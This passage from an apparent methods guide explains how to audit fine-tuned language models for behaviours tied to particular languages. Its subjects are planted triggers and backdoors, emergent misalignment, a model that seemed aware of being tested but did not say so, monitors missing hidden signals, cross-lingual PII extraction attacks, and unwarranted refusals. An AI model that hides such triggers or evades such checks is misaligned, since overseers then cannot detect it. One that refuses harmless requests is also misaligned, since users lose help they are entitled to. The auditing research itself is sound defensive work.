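| Portuguese | To look for spread to a closely related language |
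| Yoruba | To look for spread to a distant language with little training text |

English belongs in the set of audited languages mainly because so much of the earlier evidence is in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found almost ten times as much work on English as on Chinese, the next most studied language. About half of the English-only safety publications did not name the language they studied.

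Each request should come in a plain version and in a version that copies the system prompt, layout and typical length of the training data. The requests should also vary in how close they are to the training subject. In a small example, *Spillover model organism*, the Hugging Face user cds-jb trained Qwen3 14B on 48 invented documents placing Monaco in Spain. The test questions ranged from Monaco itself, through other very small states such as Andorra, to countries on other continents. The average probability of answering "Spain" was 0.52 for topics close to Monaco and 0.04 for distant ones, so an auditor who asked only about Brazil and Japan would have found almost nothing.

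A model's behaviour also varies between runs of the same prompt, and an auditor can mistake this variation for an effect of language. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, gave models the same tasks in 41 languages, twice in each language, and compared the steps they chose, such as translating a text before answering. With random sampling, the similarity between two runs averaged 0.70 in the same language and 0.60 across languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three-quarters of the 0.40 shortfall from perfect agreement across languages was therefore also present between runs in the same language. When the models always chose the most likely token, the figures were 0.84 and 0.61, so a real difference between languages remained. An auditor should run each model twice on the same prompts before comparing languages.

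### How many responses to collect

If a behaviour occurs independently in a share $p$ of responses, the chance that $n$ responses all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Rate of the behaviour | Responses per language | Responses for 30 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 330 |
| 2% | 149 | 4,470 |
| 1% | 299 | 8,970 |
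| 0.4% | 748 | 22,440 |

These numbers are for one model and one version of each prompt. Four languages, two formats and two models make 16 combinations, or 2,384 responses at the 2% rate.

The top and bottom rows match GPT-4o's misalignment with and without a code-style prompt, after training on a mix of insecure code and chat. Copying the training format in the prompt reduced the work needed to find the problem by a factor of at least 68.

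Splitting 149 responses across 30 languages works if the behaviour is equally common in all of them. If it is confined to one language, only about five responses will be in that language, and an auditor will have less than a 10% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 2%. Sampling 149 responses in every language raises the chance to 95%, but only for each language separately. If the behaviour occurs at 2% in all 30, the chance of seeing it in every one is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. Raising that to 95% takes 316 responses per language, or 9,480 in all.

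Responses to the same prompt are not independent, because some prompts may bring out the behaviour every time and others never. Suppose 2% of possible prompts always bring it out. Asking 15 prompts ten times each yields 150 responses but only a 26% chance of including at least one of them, whereas asking 149 different prompts once each gives a 95% chance.

### Translating the prompts

How closely a translation should follow the original depends on what the auditor wants to find. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, studied email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles that models had memorised from English web pages. They gave each model the 200 tokens that came before such a detail and checked whether it produced the detail exactly. The attack also worked when they translated the text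 into Italian, Spanish, French or German. With these translated prompts, models with stronger multilingual abilities reproduced a larger share of the details they had leaked in English.

The success rate dropped sharply when a paraphrase replaced the original wording, even in English. Memorised details differ from learned behaviours, but the result suggests that a loose translation can remove a cue that a close one would preserve.

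*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a report on a joint test by national AI safety institutes, seems to give the opposite advice. It concludes that literal translation is not enough because English names left in a prompt produce a mixture of languages and some requests change their legal meaning. For example, one prompt concerned infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team evaluated the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful. Machine translation into Cantonese also kept drifting into Mandarin and needed heavy correction.

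An audit needs both close translations and rewritten prompts. Close translations are better for checking whether a cue from the training data works in another language, while rewritten prompts are better for estimating what speakers of that language will encounter. Native speakers should check both.

### Judges that miss harm in some languages

The joint test is also the best evidence here on how far models can replace people as judges. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom translated over 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. A third model judged the answers, and human annotators checked its verdicts.

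| Language | Verdicts on which judge and annotators differed | Equivalent number in 149 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | 28 |
| Telugu | 15.0% | 22 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | 16 |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 13 |
| French | 8.3% | 12 |
| Korean | 6.7% | 10 |

In the other four languages, including English, they differed on at most 5%. The amount of training text can't explain the ranking, since Japanese has far more than Telugu.

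The judge and the annotator disagreed most often when an answer opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether a DNA test was possible. The answer explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The annotator did not accept this answer, but the judge did because of the warnings, and errors like this make a model look safer than it is.

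According to the human verdicts, the share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The judge's error rate in Japanese was larger than that, so an auditor relying on the judge could have found a false gap or missed a real one. The human verdicts are also limited because most languages had few annotators and the published results come from one run per language. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages, and only Japan and Australia repeated any of them independently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no record that Kenya, which annotated the Kiswahili answers, had any right to choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation.

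An auditor can correct for a judge's errors after measuring them. If the judge catches a share $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, a true rate $p$ produces the observed rate

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Telugu, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers in each language ($f$). If the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in Telugu ($s$), it would report harmful rates of 19.6% and 13.6%. The trait would appear weaker in Telugu only because of the judge. To estimate $s$ and $f$, speakers of each language have to label a sample of answers in that language. The sample should include answers from both the original and the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning may have changed how often answers open with a warning.

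False alarms also increase the sample size needed. If the judge flags 3% of harmless answers, one flagged answer is weak evidence. A true rise from 0% to 2% would appear as a rise from 3% to 4.9%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 1,600 responses from each model. Having a speaker of the language read the flagged answers takes much less work, since 149 responses would contain only four or five false alarms.

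An auditor without speakers of the languages being tested can at least give the judge the same answer in several languages and compare its verdicts. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats agreement between such verdicts as a requirement for a reliable judge. But a judge that overlooks harm after a warning could make the same mistake in every language, and its verdicts would then agree despite being wrong.

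### Answers that fit no category

Some answers are neither harmful nor safe. One Telugu question in the joint test was whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. The model called him a film star in garbled Telugu, then switched to English and discussed the American actress Reese Witherspoon. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such answers during the exercise, and they recommend more specific labels for gibberish, off-topic answers and mixed languages.

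The measured rate of harmful answers depends on whether the auditor counts incoherent ones in the total. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 200 answers in Yoruba, of which 20 are harmful, 80 are safe and 100 are incoherent. The harmful share is 10% of all answers but 20% of the coherent ones. The first figure is a better measure of how often users would receive harmful text, and the second of how the model behaves when it can produce a coherent answer. If fine-tuning also improved the model's Yoruba, the first figure could rise while the second stayed the same, so an audit should report both.

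Scoring software can also create false differences. Mukherjee and colleagues used a simple text-matching rule to extract the steps from each answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B often formatted its steps in a way the rule could not parse, which looked like failure in many languages. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the model's measured accuracy 26-fold but barely changed its accuracy on the answers that could be parsed. Some similarity measures also give two empty answers a perfect score, which makes a model that has stopped answering look consistent.

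### Searching for cues nobody suspects

All these tests use cues that the auditor already suspects. SURF, a companion to TURF, searches for others. The auditor describes a kind of failure, such as refusing a harmless request, and the tool looks for prompts that cause it. It builds the prompts from a list of attributes, for example "The query is in Russian" or "The query is about cars". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts with up to five attributes each, and a judge scores the target model's answers from 0 to 100. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and gives each attribute $a$ the weight

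$$w(a) = \sum_{j\,:\,a\in A_j} s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the score of kept prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is its set of attributes. If two kept prompts in Russian score 90 and 80 and one about cars scores 40, the weights are 170 and 40. The next round then uses Russian about four times as often as cars.

Murray and colleagues collected 75 final prompts for each model and type of failure. In Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, all 75 prompts caused unwarranted refusals, but only 1% did in Claude Opus 4.5. The share that made a model wrongly contradict the user ranged from 9% in Opus 4.5 to 85% in Tülu 3. These percentages measure how often the search succeeded, not how often ordinary users encounter the failures. A low rate can mean that the model is robust or that the search went badly. Reworded versions of the best prompts usually still caused the failures in tens of percent of responses,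 so the failures didn't depend only on exact wording.

A search of this kind could show that a failure depends on language, but Murray and colleagues did not compare languages systematically. One of the failures they published was in Dutch. A user described having severe cancer, a young son and large debts, and Gemini 3 responded with a detached analysis of whether treatment was worthwhile.

SURF needs a description of the failure, which an auditor may not have. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, try to get one from the model. Their method, SAR, freezes the fine-tuned model and trains a small adapter that makes the model describe its own behaviour. They find a direction for the behaviour by subtracting the model's average state on neutral prompts from its average state on the fine-tuning prompts. The adapter keeps the state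 close to that direction while the model answers general questions, such as whether anything about its responses is unusual.

SAR was tested on versions of Qwen3 14B with seven planted behaviours, including the poisoned fish recipes, and on one control. Each model answered 100 questions five times, and a question counted as a hit if any of the five answers described the behaviour. SAR's average hit rate was 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier method called Introspection Adapters. In 29% of answers, SAR described a behaviour the model did not have, compared with 59% for Introspection Adapters. An auditor would therefore still have to check every report by testing the model.

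One planted behaviour was replying in French whenever a rare tag appeared in an English prompt. Introspection Adapters never detected it. In one training run, SAR's hit rate was at most 8% while the model had barely learned the behaviour and above 50% once it had. This suggests that the reports depend on what the model has learned and don't just repeat its training data. However, "I switch to French" counted as a hit even without any mention of the tag, so the scores measure how well SAR finds the behaviour, not how well it finds the cue. An auditor could run SURF to search for the cue, with the reported behaviour as the description it requires.

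SAR's questions and reports were all in English, and its method has a likely weakness for models trained in another language. If the fine-tuning prompts are in Spanish and the neutral ones in English, the subtraction gives

$$v = (\mu_{\text{Sp}} - \mu_{\text{En}}) + (\bar r_{\text{training}} - \bar r_{\text{neutral}})$$

The first part is the difference between the means for the two languages. This difference could dominate the direction and lead to reports about speaking Spanish rather than about giving bad advice. Neutral prompts in Spanish would remove the difference, though Kutsyk and Zieliński did not test this.

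### Looking inside the model

Other tools compare a model's internals before and after fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They found that this helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviour in models with planted triggers and models with emergent misalignment. The neurons they selected also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

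A tool can also turn internal activity directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards close reconstructions, so a description has to preserve information about the state, but nothing directly requires it to be true or readable. The team used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't mention it. On a benchmark where automated auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model, auditors with the tool did better than those without it, and they could succeed without the training data.

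Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that tools for inspecting a model's internal activity are becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The main results for neuron comparison and text descriptions are not broken down by language, so an auditor has no measured success rate for detecting a trait that appears only in Yoruba.

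### A phrase that switches the output language

How much an internal inspection can reveal depends on how a cue travels through the model. Two studies by overlapping teams in France examined this in Gaperon, a family of models trained mainly on English and French. During pretraining, its developers planted a harmless trigger of three Latin words that makes the model continue an English text in French. Another phrase switches it to German.

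Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the real phrases with invented Latin phrases of the same length. They ranked the attention heads by how much each contributed to the switch. They then ranked the heads again on ordinary text, where the model continues in French because the text so far is French. Between three and six of the top ten heads appeared in both rankings, depending on the language and the model's size, compared with almost none expected by chance.

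Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. Removing them had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, so the evidence that the shared heads are necessary is much stronger for German. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models produce French almost by default because so much of their training text was French.

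Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the eight-billion-weight model. For each of its 32 layers, they trained a classifier to distinguish English from French internal states. The classifiers recognised ordinary French at every layer. After the trigger, the classifiers labelled the state as English through most of the middle and late layers, and clearly as French only at the last layer. The signal was still present at every layer, because replacing the last token's state at any layer prevented the switch.

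Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal is orthogonal to the model's usual direction for language. This is uncertain because they found no stable direction for French in layers 16 to 29, and the classifiers were trained on only 30 pairs of sentences. A safer conclusion is that a language classifier can miss a signal that determines the output language.

The two results are compatible. The shared heads that stood out most for French in this model are in layers 27 and 30, after most of the layers where the classifiers detected only English. Lasnier and colleagues examined only attention heads, while Kulumba and colleagues traced about 63% of the effect to another component in the final layer. The signal may therefore pass through the middle layers in an unfamiliar form and use the model's ordinary components for French near the end.

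The shared heads could help an auditor, because a monitor could watch components already known to produce a behaviour. The hidden signal makes it risky to rely on the middle layers, where a check for signs of French would have found nothing wrong with this model. A check near the end would work better, but by then the model is about to write in French, and an ordinary test of its output would reveal the same thing. Both tests need to include the trigger.

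The trigger does not have to be exact, so a search has several chances to find it. Five of the six orders of the three words worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. Both studies concern a harmless phrase planted during pretraining in one model family, so a harmful behaviour that became tied to a language during fine-tuning may work differently.

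### Reporting a clean result

Suppose 149 different Spanish requests produce no harmful answers from the fine-tuned model. If its true rate on such requests were 2% or more, the auditor would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing one. A rate of 2% or more is therefore unlikely for Spanish requests of this kind with the system prompt used in the test. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful Spanish answers, this 2% limit rises to 2.5%. Using a tool to search for cues and finding none does not lower the limit.

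Each language needs its own limit, because an average can hide a failure. Yong and colleagues recalculated published scores for Vicuna, an older open model, in ten languages. It averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 to 82.2), but its lowest score in any language was 62.6, compared with 70.1 for PaLM 2.

Incoherent answers weaken the statement further. If 60 of 149 Yoruba answers are incoherent and the other 89 are harmless, the limit for coherent answers is about 3.3%. Even in Spanish, a clean result does not establish that the model is safe to release. If the true rate of harmful answers were 1%, a sample of 149 responses would contain none about 22% of the time, but a million similar requests would produce about 10,000.
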